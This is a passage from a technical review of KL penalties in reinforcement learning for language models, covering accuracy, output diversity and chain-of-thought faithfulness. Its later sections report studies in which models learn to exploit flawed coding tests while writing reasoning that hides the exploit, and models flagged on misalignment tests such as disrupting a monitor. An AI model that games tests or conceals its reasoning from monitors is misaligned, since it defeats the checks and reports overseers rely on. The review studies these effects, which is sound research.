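GRPO without a penalty can also increase hacking. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong string, the shared weights spread it across problems, and the hack fraction rose by 0.66. Pulling that policy back toward the base model would have reduced the hacking. Li, Pandey and Chen conclude that the penalty helps only if the base model's mix of right answers and hacks is better than the mix training would reach without it. Their model is tiny and they planted the hacks in its initial training, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about large models. In ten runs with different seeds,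 though, the penalty restored the base model's mix of right answers and hacks, as the formula predicts.

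## Experiments on accuracy, stability and diversity under verifiable rewards

When a program checks a model's answers, there is much less need for a KL penalty to prevent reward hacking. The penalty might still keep training from collapsing or keep the model's answers varied, though it might also lower accuracy. Experiments that train the same model with and without the penalty have produced conflicting results on all three effects. Most are small side experiments in papers about something else, and few repeat a run with a second seed.

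### Accuracy and stability

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, makes the best-known argument for dropping the KL penalty but does not test its removal. It argues that RLHF should adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model learning to write long chains of thought can end up far from it, so the restriction is unnecessary. With Qwen2.5-32B as the base model, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30 points with plain GRPO to 50 with all of the paper's techniques. The paper's breakdown attributes those 20 points to five other changes, such as a looser upper limit for clipping, and has no entry for removing the penalty. The argument also applies only to strong penalties, since at β = 0.001 a policy 100 nats from the reference loses only 0.1 in reward.

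Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts video, on questions about rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far apart two objects are. Training collapsed without the KL penalty (β = 0) but not with a small one (β = 0.0001). Their evidence is a single plot of the format reward, which measures whether a response uses the required tags, not whether the answer is right.

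The effect of such a small β is surprising, because a penalty this weak barely changes the best attainable success rate. One possible reason is that only the penalty acts on the policy when all 14 sampled answers to a question score the same. Liao and colleagues suggest instead that spatial questions may be a special case.

Some reports of collapse at β = 0 concern a KL penalty that doesn't use a fixed reference. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO failed without its KL term when the reward came only at the end. That term pulled the policy toward the version that had generated the current batch, and the models had no pre-trained reference, so the result is not evidence about penalties that use a fixed one.

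In most other comparisons, the penalty lowers accuracy slightly or slows learning. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) and *AGPO* (2026) found differences of about a point. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write code for graphics processors, and its outputs sometimes degenerated into nonsense and repetition. When the developers added the penalty to fix this, the reward levelled off, so they limited the size of the gradients instead, which worked. *APO* (2025) found that a model that handles images and text had better reasoning scores without the penalty and better general scores with it. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move to a requested viewpoint and found that reinforcement learning did harm at both penalty strengths.

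| Experiment | Model or task | β | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, questions about videos | 0 and 0.0001 | Collapse at 0 only |
| *Self-Aligned Reward* | GRPO, five benchmarks | With and without | 53.4% with, 54.0% without |
| *AGPO* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 | 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% |
| *Kevin* | Code for graphics processors | 0 and 0.001 | Reward levels off at 0.001 |
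| *APO* | Images and text | With and without | Steadier training with it, lower reasoning scores |
| *Where to Look* | Reaching a viewpoint | 0.05 and 0.01 | 24.8% before training, then 15.0% and 9.4% |

In *Where to Look*, a stronger penalty gave better results only because it prevented more of the damage from that stage of training, and skipping the stage would have been better still. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, removing the penalty slightly raised accuracy when the only reward was for correctness, but lowered accuracy when a second reward that shortened the answers was added. In the second case, removing the penalty also made the answers even shorter. Both papers' results suggest that the penalty limits how much the reward changes the policy, whether the change is good or bad.

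### Critical tokens

A uniform penalty may hold a model back most at the few points where it has to change. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* by Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud studied this with an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained it from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits, with the working written out in a fixed format, and then used reinforcement learning on numbers with one or two more digits. The reward was 1 for a correct final sum and 0 otherwise.

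Longer numbers cause mistakes in a few predictable places. A model that has seen only three-digit numbers tends to process 1381 + 1328 as if the numbers were shorter. The paper calls a token critical if it meets two conditions. A mistake there almost always makes the final answer wrong, and the pre-trained model is much less certain there than in the rest of its output. The measure of certainty is

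$$J = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the pre-trained model's next-token distribution and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy. $J$ is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it spreads it evenly. On critical tokens, $J$ was 0.33 below the average for other tokens at N = 3 and 0.13 below it at N = 7.

The modified penalty multiplies each token's log ratio by a power of this certainty:

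$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[J^{\kappa} \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

(The paper writes the exponent κ as β, which has another meaning here.) If there are 20 possible characters and the reference splits its probability evenly between two of them, $J$ is 0.77, and with κ = 10 the penalty keeps only 7% of its strength. Where $J$ is 0.99, it keeps 90%. This leaves the policy fairly free to change where the reference's prediction was uncertain, while the penalty still limits changes to the routine parts of the calculation.

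They tested this at N = 7, with reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers. The model with the modified penalty clearly outperformed the one with the standard penalty. They also tracked the probability of the right prediction on two critical tokens, which rose and stayed high under the modified penalty but often fell back to its starting level under the standard one. The gain held for exponents spanning several orders of magnitude. A faulty KL estimator is unlikely to explain the gain, because they used K2 in the loss, which has the correct gradient at each token.

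The title claims more than this experiment supports, because the experiment compares two penalties and doesn't show that either is better than none. The paper acknowledges that the weighting can't help where the reference model is confidently wrong. The idea would be more convincing with evidence that large models have a similarly small set of uncertain, decisive tokens.

### One answer or many

Average accuracy can rise while the range of problems that a model can solve shrinks. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no penalty on 2,000 competition problems:

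| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The fall on the training problems is more informative, because it would not occur if the policy maximised the reward. It is probably due to incomplete training or interference between prompts.

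When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty toward the more varied base model, with β = 0.001, pass@1 was similar to training without the penalty but pass@128 was much lower. They report this for one model, and only as a plot. In a separate test, they raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This recovered only a little of the lost pass@k, so a penalty that only kept entropy high would not fully restore it.

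Others found something different with similar penalties. In *AGPO*, pass@256 hardly changed between β = 0 and β = 0.001, at 96.6% and 96.3% on MATH and 76.8% and 76.6% on the 2024 AIME. Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models with no penalty and with GRPO's usual K3 term in the loss. These are the averages of their pass@16 scores over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | No penalty | K3 in the loss |
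|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 36.2% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| 4B | 47.5% | 59.1% | 68.3% |
| 30B | 55.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% |

The KL penalty raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on all six benchmarks and lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's score on all six. The smallest model gained on three and lost on three. All the trained models beat their base models in these experiments. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake trained ones only at larger k.

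The clearest evidence that a penalty can preserve variety comes from a much smaller model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduces planning to finding a path between two nodes of a graph. The researchers first analysed policy gradient training with a reward of 1 for a valid path, 0 otherwise, and no baseline. Suppose two next steps are both right and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Every sample earns the reward, so each update makes the sampled step more likely. Sampling the first step might move the policy to (0.6, 0.4), and sampling the second might move it to (0.4, 0.6). These moves average to zero, but either one leaves the policy less even, and nothing in the training pushes it back towards an even split. They prove that once the policy makes no mistakes, the expected KL from an even split over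 the right steps to the policy never falls.

This drift depends on the lack of a baseline. Under GRPO, it could continue only on problems the policy still sometimes gets wrong, because every answer has zero advantage when the whole group is right.

Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to write paths through a graph with 100 nodes, and counted the distinct correct paths in 100 samples for each pair of end points. Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100%, but the number of distinct correct paths kept falling until the model wrote only one for each pair. Further training then lowered accuracy on new pairs. With a penalty, the model kept more paths but had lower training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects.

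A second theorem describes where training with the penalty can settle. At such a point, the probability of each next step $k$ is either zero or satisfies

$$q(k) \propto q_{\text{base}}(k)\, e^{p(k)/\lambda}$$

where λ is the penalty coefficient and $p(k)$ is the chance of completing a valid path after that step. This is the exponential formula for the penalised optimum, applied to one step at a time. The zero case means that a step can stay lost once the policy has dropped it completely.

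Wang and colleagues call the penalty a double-edged sword because it keeps valid steps from vanishing but also keeps steps that the base model rarely takes from becoming common. The formula doesn't imply a large loss of accuracy. At λ = 0.1, it raises the probability of a step that always leads to the target by a factor of about 22,000 relative to a dead end. The lower accuracy in their runs must therefore come from a larger λ or from training that hadn't reached a good solution.

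### Forward KL and other divergences

*The Choice of Divergence* attributes lost variety to the reverse KL and proposes a forward KL instead. Before training, the reference model answers each question eight times. Questions it nearly always gets right go into a "near-perfect" set, and the rest go into an "exploration" set. The policy trains on the exploration set with the reward and no divergence penalty. On the near-perfect set, it trains without the reward, using only a penalty for diverging from the reference, estimated from the reference's stored answers.

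With the forward KL, this second part is supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from an earlier version of the model. The reference's log probabilities are constants, so reducing $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \log \pi(y)]$ means making the stored answers more probable, and the reference model doesn't need to run during training. The paper also tests the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

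The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using questions from the Bird dataset. The reverse-KL run used a coefficient of 0.01. Spider is a second set of database questions. The last column averages pass@k, with k from 8 to 64, over six sets of mathematics problems. Greedy accuracy is measured by always taking the most probable token.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
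|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| JS divergence | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On the training task, the reverse KL preserved variety about as well as the forward KL and better than no penalty. The evidence against it comes from the other tasks, where it did no better than no penalty and, in mathematics, did worse.

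When the training questions were themselves mathematical, reinforcement learning reduced the range of problems Llama could solve but increased the range for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama's average pass@k was 55.1% before training, 51.8% after training with no penalty, 49.6% with the reverse KL and 54.4% with the forward KL. Qwen's figures, in the same order, were 65.4%, 67.7%, 68.0% and 70.4%. The forward KL scored higher than the reverse KL for both models.

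These comparisons change more than the direction of the divergence. The forward-KL method also applies no penalty on hard questions, removes the reward from easy ones and rehearses only correct answers. A reverse-KL penalty on the same split of questions would be a fairer baseline. The results are good evidence for having a model rehearse its own correct answers, but weaker evidence that the reverse KL's mode-seeking is at fault.

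Yao and colleagues found the opposite order in 2026. The reverse KL gave better results than the forward KL on Qwen3-1.7B, within their method that adds the penalties on later tokens. With K3-type formulas for both, pass@16 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 84.8% for the reverse KL and 75.6% for the forward KL. The reverse KL also did better on four of the other five benchmarks. They suggest that the forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

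The results may conflict because the two forward penalties use samples from different models. Yao and colleagues estimate the forward KL from the current policy's samples, which can't restore an answer that the policy has stopped giving. The other penalty uses stored answers from the reference, which still include that answer. The theoretical advantage of a forward KL, its strong penalty on lost behaviour, therefore depends on which model generates the samples.

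The distribution-matching method of Li and colleagues does not change the KL penalty toward the reference model, so its gains over GRPO are not evidence about the penalty's effect. On hard optimisation problems stated in text, its solutions scored 43.9% on the paper's quality measure, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The gain in mathematics was 2.0%.

### Long runs with reference resets

The strongest practical case for keeping a KL penalty comes from NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), which describes prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Training covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs. The penalty used the K3 estimator with a coefficient of β = 0.0001. When validation scores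 fell or stopped improving, the developers often reset the reference model and cleared the optimiser's stored state.

Average accuracy rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code, 25.1% on science and 54.8% on logic puzzles. A shorter comparison suggests that the KL penalty slows the loss of entropy. With plain GRPO at β = 0, entropy dropped sharply early on and stayed low, while at β = 0.0001 it stayed higher. A looser upper clip and an adjustable entropy bonus also helped preserve entropy. The final recipe combined the penalty with the looser clip.

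They explain the resets by saying that the KL term increasingly dominates the loss as the policy moves away from the reference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, repeats this explanation and says it is why standard training stalls after a few hundred steps. The explanation is hard to reconcile with such a small coefficient. At β = 0.0001, the pull of K3 on a sampled token matches a typical advantage only if the token is about 10,000 times less likely under the policy than under the reference. Such tokens occur occasionally, and the KL sometimes spiked. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and several coincided with new data or settings, so the benefit may not come from the new reference.

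The scores in *Scaling Up RL* are averages over 16 samples, not pass@k at large k, so they show that ProRL's long training with a penalty made some rare answers common, but not that the base model would have missed those answers in several hundred attempts. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in a box when the checker required tags, and so failed even simple arithmetic. On some harder puzzles the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which Liu, Diao and colleagues attribute to missing skills or knowledge.

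They also did not train for as long without a penalty. The result therefore shows that long training can produce large gains with a weak penalty and resets, but not that the penalty was necessary for those gains.

### Why the results conflict

The strength of the starting model explains some of the disagreement. The KL penalty keeps a model close to the reference's behaviour, so it should help a capable model and hinder a weak one. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue this from practice, noting that researchers who reject the penalty often start from base models with no fine-tuning, while their own work started from a model that could already reason.

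There are exceptions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes an experiment in which the developers of Skywork-OR1 trained a 7-billion-parameter relative of NVIDIA's starting model. With the penalty, the KL fell quickly toward zero and the score on the 2024 AIME stopped improving, so they removed the penalty. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, which used the same recipe for all three models, the penalty helped the second-strongest model and hurt the strongest.

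Short runs may miss the penalty's benefits, because outputs lose variety gradually. In Yue and colleagues' run without a penalty, pass@256 on new problems fell by 0.8 points in the first 150 steps and by 2.7 points in the last 150. *AGPO* recommends β = 0 but also reports that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of steps at that setting. A penalty can also help when training uses samples from earlier versions of the model, as in the asynchronous runs that failed without a small one.

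Many experiments described as tests of a reverse-KL penalty use the K3 estimator in the loss, where it has a forward-KL gradient at each token. If the reverse-KL run in *The Choice of Divergence* did this, both of the penalties compared in the paper were of the forward type at each token, and they differed mainly in which model generated the samples and which questions the penalty covered.

The best penalty setting can depend on whether a developer wants one good answer, measured by greedy accuracy, or can check many, measured by pass@16. *The Choice of Divergence* varied how many of its 8,958 SQL questions received the JS penalty. When the penalty covered 2,248 of them, greedy accuracy was 62.8% and pass@16 was 72.4%. When it covered all of them, greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO without a penalty, while pass@16 rose to 76.6%, above the untrained model.

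Many of the differences are small enough to be chance. *The Choice of Divergence* repeated its SQL training three times, which is unusual in this literature. Yao and colleagues give error ranges, but these come from resampling the answers of a single trained model, so they leave out the variation between training runs. One of their side experiments suggests that this variation could be large. When they subtracted an average from the K3 penalties to try to correct the penalties' one-sided push, pass@16 fell from 84.8% to 68.3% on MATH500 and rose from 11.8% to 19.9% on the 2025 AIME. The drop on MATH500 is nearly twice the gap between forward and reverse KL on the same problems, and many times larger than the one-point differences in *AGPO* and *Self-Aligned Reward*.

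## Experiments on written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. In RLVR, the reward usually depends only on the answer, but a KL penalty that covers every token also affects the chain of thought. It favours reasoning that the reference model would be likely to write, whether or not that reasoning describes how the trained model arrives at its answer.

### The penalty as a reward on reasoning

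Write the response $y$ as a chain of thought $c$ followed by an answer $a$. The log ratio in the penalty then splits in two:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, c)}$$

The first part, multiplied by −β, acts as a reward on the reasoning alone, which often makes up most of the response. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a reasoning trace into long stretches of text and the single-token decisions between them. Each stretch has 100 to 500 tokens, so the text contributes roughly a hundred times as many terms to the penalty as the decisions do. But one changed decision can have a larger log ratio than hundreds of nearly unchanged tokens combined, so the text doesn't necessarily account for most of the penalty.

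For an example, take a programming problem that is too hard for the model, with tests that a program can pass through a flaw without solving anything. Suppose the reference writes an ordinary attempt at the problem 99% of the time and reasoning that describes the flaw 1% of the time. It exploits the flaw after one in a thousand of the ordinary attempts, and half the time after describing it. A policy that always exploits the flaw could do so after either kind of reasoning:

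| Reasoning before the exploit | KL on the reasoning (nats) | KL on the answer (nats) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt | 0.01 | 6.91 | 6.92 |
| Describes the flaw | 4.61 | 0.69 | 5.30 |

Describing the flaw incurs a smaller total KL penalty. In the reference model, 83% of exploits follow a description of the flaw. The exact optimum preserves the relative proportions of equally rewarded responses, so this share remains 83% at any β. The exact objective therefore does not favour misleading reasoning here.

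GRPO's usual penalty can discourage the policy from describing the flaw in its reasoning, even when it goes on to exploit it. The penalty is applied token by token in the loss and ignores how each token affects the penalties on later ones, so the reasoning tokens are penalised only by the amounts in the first column of figures. Once the policy exploits the flaw nearly every time after either kind of reasoning, the reward is about the same for both, and the penalty pulls the reasoning back toward the ordinary attempt. If we treat the reasoning as one choice and the answer as another, then at β = 0.02 the policy settles at describing the flaw in only 1% to 2% of responses. Any harm to honest reasoning may therefore depend on where the developer applies the penalty as well as on how strong it is.

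### The UK AI Security Institute's runs

The best evidence of such an effect comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), an attempt by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute to reproduce an Anthropic study of models that learn to hack their rewards. The researchers noticed transcripts in which the model tried to solve the problem in its chain of thought and then submitted a hack. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, identical except for β, had similar rates of hacking, but the run at β = 0.02 had far more of these mismatches than the run at β = 0. The prompt in both runs included an instruction that the model's reasoning must match its output. Because they had only two runs to compare, the researchers did not conclude that the KL penalty caused the difference.

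In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom published a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. They trained open models on programming problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. The tests had three known flaws, which the prompt described and asked the model not to exploit. The reward depended on passing the tests and putting the reasoning inside the required tags, but not on the content of the reasoning. The algorithm was DAPO with GRPO's KL penalty added back. A language model then judged each response, counting the reasoning as unfaithful if it did not match the output, for instance if the trained model hacked the tests without mentioning hacking in its reasoning.

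Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32b on three seeds with a KL penalty and three without. The models learned to hack in both conditions, but those trained with the penalty consistently gave more unfaithful reasoning. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the loss at β = 0.02. Qwen-2.5-32b had a high rate of unfaithful reasoning without the penalty, and the rate rose to nearly 100% with it. The researchers suspect the rate was high without the penalty because Qwen had earlier been fine-tuned on correct solutions to this kind of problem.

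Only the penalty changed and the Olmo result held across seeds, so this is better evidence of cause than most of the accuracy comparisons in the previous section. The measure is less reliable, because it depends on a language model's reading of text that may mention a hack only indirectly. It can go wrong, as it did with the GPT-OSS models, which had learned to write two reasoning traces in a row, only one of which described the hack. This became clear only after a closer look at the transcripts.

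### Why a small penalty could matter

Golechha and colleagues favour an explanation that depends on whether the model needs to reason its way to a hack. If it does, the reward for the hack also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, and this outweighs the KL penalty. If the model can produce the hack without reasoning about it, the reasoning no longer affects the reward, so the penalty returns it to what the reference model would usually write, which here is an ordinary attempt at the problem. Without a penalty, they expect the reasoning to stay faithful by default, though it may drift.

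This also explains how a penalty that makes up 2–3% of the loss can be enough. When the reasoning makes no difference to the outcome, the reward pushes it in random directions that average out over many samples, while the penalty pushes it the same way every time. Golechha and colleagues cite *Ignore the KL Penalty!* for the finding that a penalty can constrain exploration even when it makes up 1% of the loss.

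Their measurements fit this explanation. In the run with unfaithful reasoning, the KL on the reasoning tokens was much lower than in a run that rewarded faithfulness, so the reasoning had stayed close to the reference model's while the model learned to hack. They also asked three other models to find the exploits in test environments with known flaws. The models almost always found them, even though they weren't allowed to reason first. Hacks that need no written reasoning are evidently common, at least among simple hacks.

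Golechha and colleagues consider another route to the same result. The model may at first reason openly about the hack and learn when to use it, then drop the reasoning under pressure from the penalty while keeping the behaviour. In that case, the hack need not have been easy to find without reasoning. Only this second account predicts an early period of open reasoning about hacks, but the researchers say that explaining the mechanism clearly would take more experiments.

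A reader's comment on the follow-up proposes a simpler account. Two kinds of response earn the hacking reward, one with reasoning that describes the hack and one without, and the policy drifts toward whichever has the smaller penalty. As the commenter admits, this does not explain why some unfaithful reasoning remains when the penalty is not applied to the reasoning. The account also depends on how the penalty is counted. In the worked example, the response with the ordinary attempt has the larger total penalty and a smaller one only on its reasoning tokens. Repeating the runs with K1 in the reward, which makes each token's penalty include those of later tokens, would help to settle whether the token-by-token form is responsible. If it is, the effect should shrink.

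### When a reward on reasoning conflicts with the outcome

Golechha and colleagues relate their result to a framework that Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed to predict when it is safe to apply a reward to the chain of thought. The framework divides the reward into $R_{\text{out}}$, which depends on the prompt and the output, and $R_{\text{cot}}$, which depends on the prompt and the reasoning. The two conflict if reasoning that scores well on $R_{\text{cot}}$ cannot describe the computation the model needs for a high $R_{\text{out}}$. Training should then produce reasoning that hides or misstates what the model does.

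In the institute's runs, the only explicit reward on the reasoning was for using the tags, which did not conflict with the task reward. Golechha and colleagues argue that the KL penalty acted as a second, implicit $R_{\text{cot}}$ that did conflict with it, because the reference model seldom writes reasoning about exploiting tests. The framework also implies that the penalty can be harmless elsewhere. If the reference model already solves equations by writing out the steps, and the task reward is for correct solutions, the penalty favours the same reasoning that earns the reward. The danger is greatest when training teaches a behaviour that the reference model would rarely have written about.

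They conclude that a company that says it does not optimise the chain of thought should also disclose implicit rewards such as a KL penalty. Companies have had trouble keeping even explicit rewards away from the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs, and Anthropic had exposed chains of thought to grading in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. OpenAI judged that its accident probably had little effect on how well people can monitor the models. A KL penalty on all tokens is a weaker signal than a grader, but it applies in every episode.

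### Penalising only the output

If the KL penalty on reasoning tokens makes the reasoning unfaithful, a developer could exempt those tokens from it. Golechha and colleagues applied the penalty only to the final code, and the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by roughly half.

Some of what remained may be unrelated to the penalty, since Qwen's reasoning was often unfaithful without one. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* suggests two ways in which training on outputs alone can still change the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also write safe-looking reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a rewarded output more likely, because the output depends on the reasoning before it, so the reward reinforces that reasoning. A token-by-token penalty on the output could affect the reasoning only through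 the shared weights, because the program doesn't penalise reasoning tokens for what follows them.

Golechha and colleagues got better results by rewarding faithfulness. They subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the judge found the reasoning unfaithful, compared with 4 points for a successful hack, and unfaithful reasoning nearly disappeared even with the KL penalty on all tokens. But the same judge also measured the result, so, as they acknowledge, part of the improvement could be reasoning that merely satisfies the judge. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a mild problem with a related reward, given for reasoning sentences that agreed with a supplied text. The model learned to write sentences that were correct but added nothing, so the developers also had to penalise repetition.

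### Faithful hackers scored worse on misalignment tests

Removing the penalty may make models more misaligned outside the training task. Golechha and colleagues gave their trained models a set of misalignment tests unrelated to the training problems. Models that had hacked with faithful reasoning gave misaligned responses significantly more often than those that had hacked with unfaithful reasoning. This held for both the model trained without the penalty and the one trained with the penalty plus a reward for faithfulness, so the difference seems to be linked to the reasoning rather than the penalty. The researchers suggest that a model that repeatedly writes out a decision to cheat may absorb the attitude more deeply, while one that hacks without mentioning it may only memorise the trick.

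A low misalignment score could also partly reflect poor detection, a possibility raised in the March study, because a model that has learned not to write about its aims may be harder to catch on tests that look for signs of bad intent. Results from the March study also vary a lot. Olmo-7B averaged 4.0% on the misalignment tests without a penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02, although its reasoning was much less faithful with the penalty. Most of the signal came from two tests, one on disrupting a monitor and the other on framing a colleague. The link between faithful reasoning and misalignment is worth following up, but it is too early to treat it as a general trade-off.

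The follow-up has other limits, most of which Golechha and colleagues state. It covers a few open models and three simple hacks that work on every problem, which makes them easy to memorise. More varied or difficult hacks might require a model to keep reasoning about them. Developers may also train their best models for faithful reasoning, or filter out environments with flaws. Golechha and colleagues don't know which companies use a KL penalty on reasoning when training production models, so they can't estimate how often the effect occurs in production.

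Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without a KL penalty. In one setting, the March study first trained Olmo-32B on synthetic documents about the hacks, then gave it the prompt that described them. The model hacked without mentioning this in its reasoning, apparently with β at zero.

### Reasoning that the answer does not need

The explanation above depends on answers that do not need the reasoning before them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that this is common after RLVR even when there is nothing to hack. They cut a chain of thought short after each token, forced the model to answer, and compared the probability $p_k$ of its final answer after $k$ tokens with the probability $p_T$ after the whole chain:

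$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\ \|\ \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and CIR is the causal importance of reasoning. The score is zero if the model assigns its answer the same probability before and after the reasoning.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 puzzle and algorithm tasks. The score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. They also measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and this measure fell on 17 tasks. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason, or slightly better. In one extreme case, a Llama model's whole chain of thought shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

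On hard competition mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51. Across the 40 tasks, the two measures of reasoning rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Outcome rewards evidently shape the reasoning only when solving the task depends on it.

Yu and colleagues varied the rewards and the fine-tuning but not the KL penalty, so their results are not evidence for or against it. They do show that dropping the penalty doesn't guarantee reasoning that affects the answer. Supervised fine-tuning on 64 example traces from a stronger model, done before reinforcement learning, raised final causal importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4 on eight tasks that had ended with scores near zero. Adding a reward for causal importance during training also raised it, with no loss of accuracy. The fine-tuned model should also make a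 better reference for a KL penalty, because the penalty would then preserve reasoning that the model uses.

### Length

In translation, a KL penalty can change the reasoning without changing the result. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models to think inside tags and then translate between English and Chinese. The reward combined a format check with automatic measures of translation quality. To test the effect of the KL penalty, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.01 and with β = 0, and ran the experiment three times.

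Without the penalty, responses first became shorter and then gradually longer. The penalty held the length down, but translation quality improved about as much either way. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 steps, before the responses had grown much. Feng and colleagues therefore set β to zero in their main runs to let the model explore different lengths, although their results give little reason to want longer responses. When they trained the model to translate without a thinking step, it scored 69.6 on one measure of English-to-Chinese quality, compared with 69.4 with thinking and 67.3 after supervised fine-tuning alone.

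Since the translations hardly depended on the reasoning, the reward had little effect on the reasoning's length, and a weak penalty could control it. The same result would be unlikely on problems that need long reasoning. GRPO's penalty compares the trained model's next-token probabilities with the reference model's, including the probability of stopping. It therefore holds responses near the length the reference would have written, rather than favouring short ones, and should keep them long if the reference is long-winded.

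### Readable language

The best argument for keeping the KL penalty on reasoning is that it keeps the text readable. The penalty keeps the model close to a reference model that was trained on human writing. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing else discourages the reasoning from turning into a mixture of languages that people can't follow. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained without a penalty might drift this way.

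Some drift does occur at β = 0. In Feng and colleagues' main runs, models that began by reasoning in English were reasoning in the target language by step 1,600, including Japanese, which was not in the training data. The reward did not require this change. The Japanese reasoning is still legible to a Japanese speaker, but someone monitoring the model in English would notice the difference.

It is less clear whether mixing languages harms the reasoning itself. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that responses with mixed languages did significantly worse on logic puzzles, but harder puzzles might cause both the mixing and the mistakes. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) provides a better test by comparing continuations from the same point in the text, with and without a language switch. It found that a switch could help, harm or make no difference. A penalty that discourages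 all switching would therefore also remove useful switches.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) comes closest to testing the penalty as a safeguard. It trains a model to move its reasoning gradually into a new language. Late in training, when the target is for nearly all the reasoning to be in that language, the method resets the reference to the current policy and turns on a KL penalty. Without the reset, the penalty would have pulled the reasoning back into the old language. Performance dropped substantially when both steps were removed, but they were not removed separately, so the penalty's share of the benefit is unknown.

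The paper also shows a weakness in rewarding the right language directly. M-Thinker, another multilingual model, answered a Thai mathematics question in a jumble of English and Chinese, yet an automatic language detector classified the response as Thai with near certainty. Penalising divergence from a reference model that writes normal Thai should discourage such text, because that model would almost never produce it.

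Models in public use can also write unreadable reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were noticeably more legible. This difference is weak evidence that a KL penalty keeps reasoning legible, because the models differ in many other ways. Golechha and colleagues also list DeepSeek among the developers whose training includes a reverse-KL-type penalty. If so, R1 produced illegible reasoning despite being trained with one.

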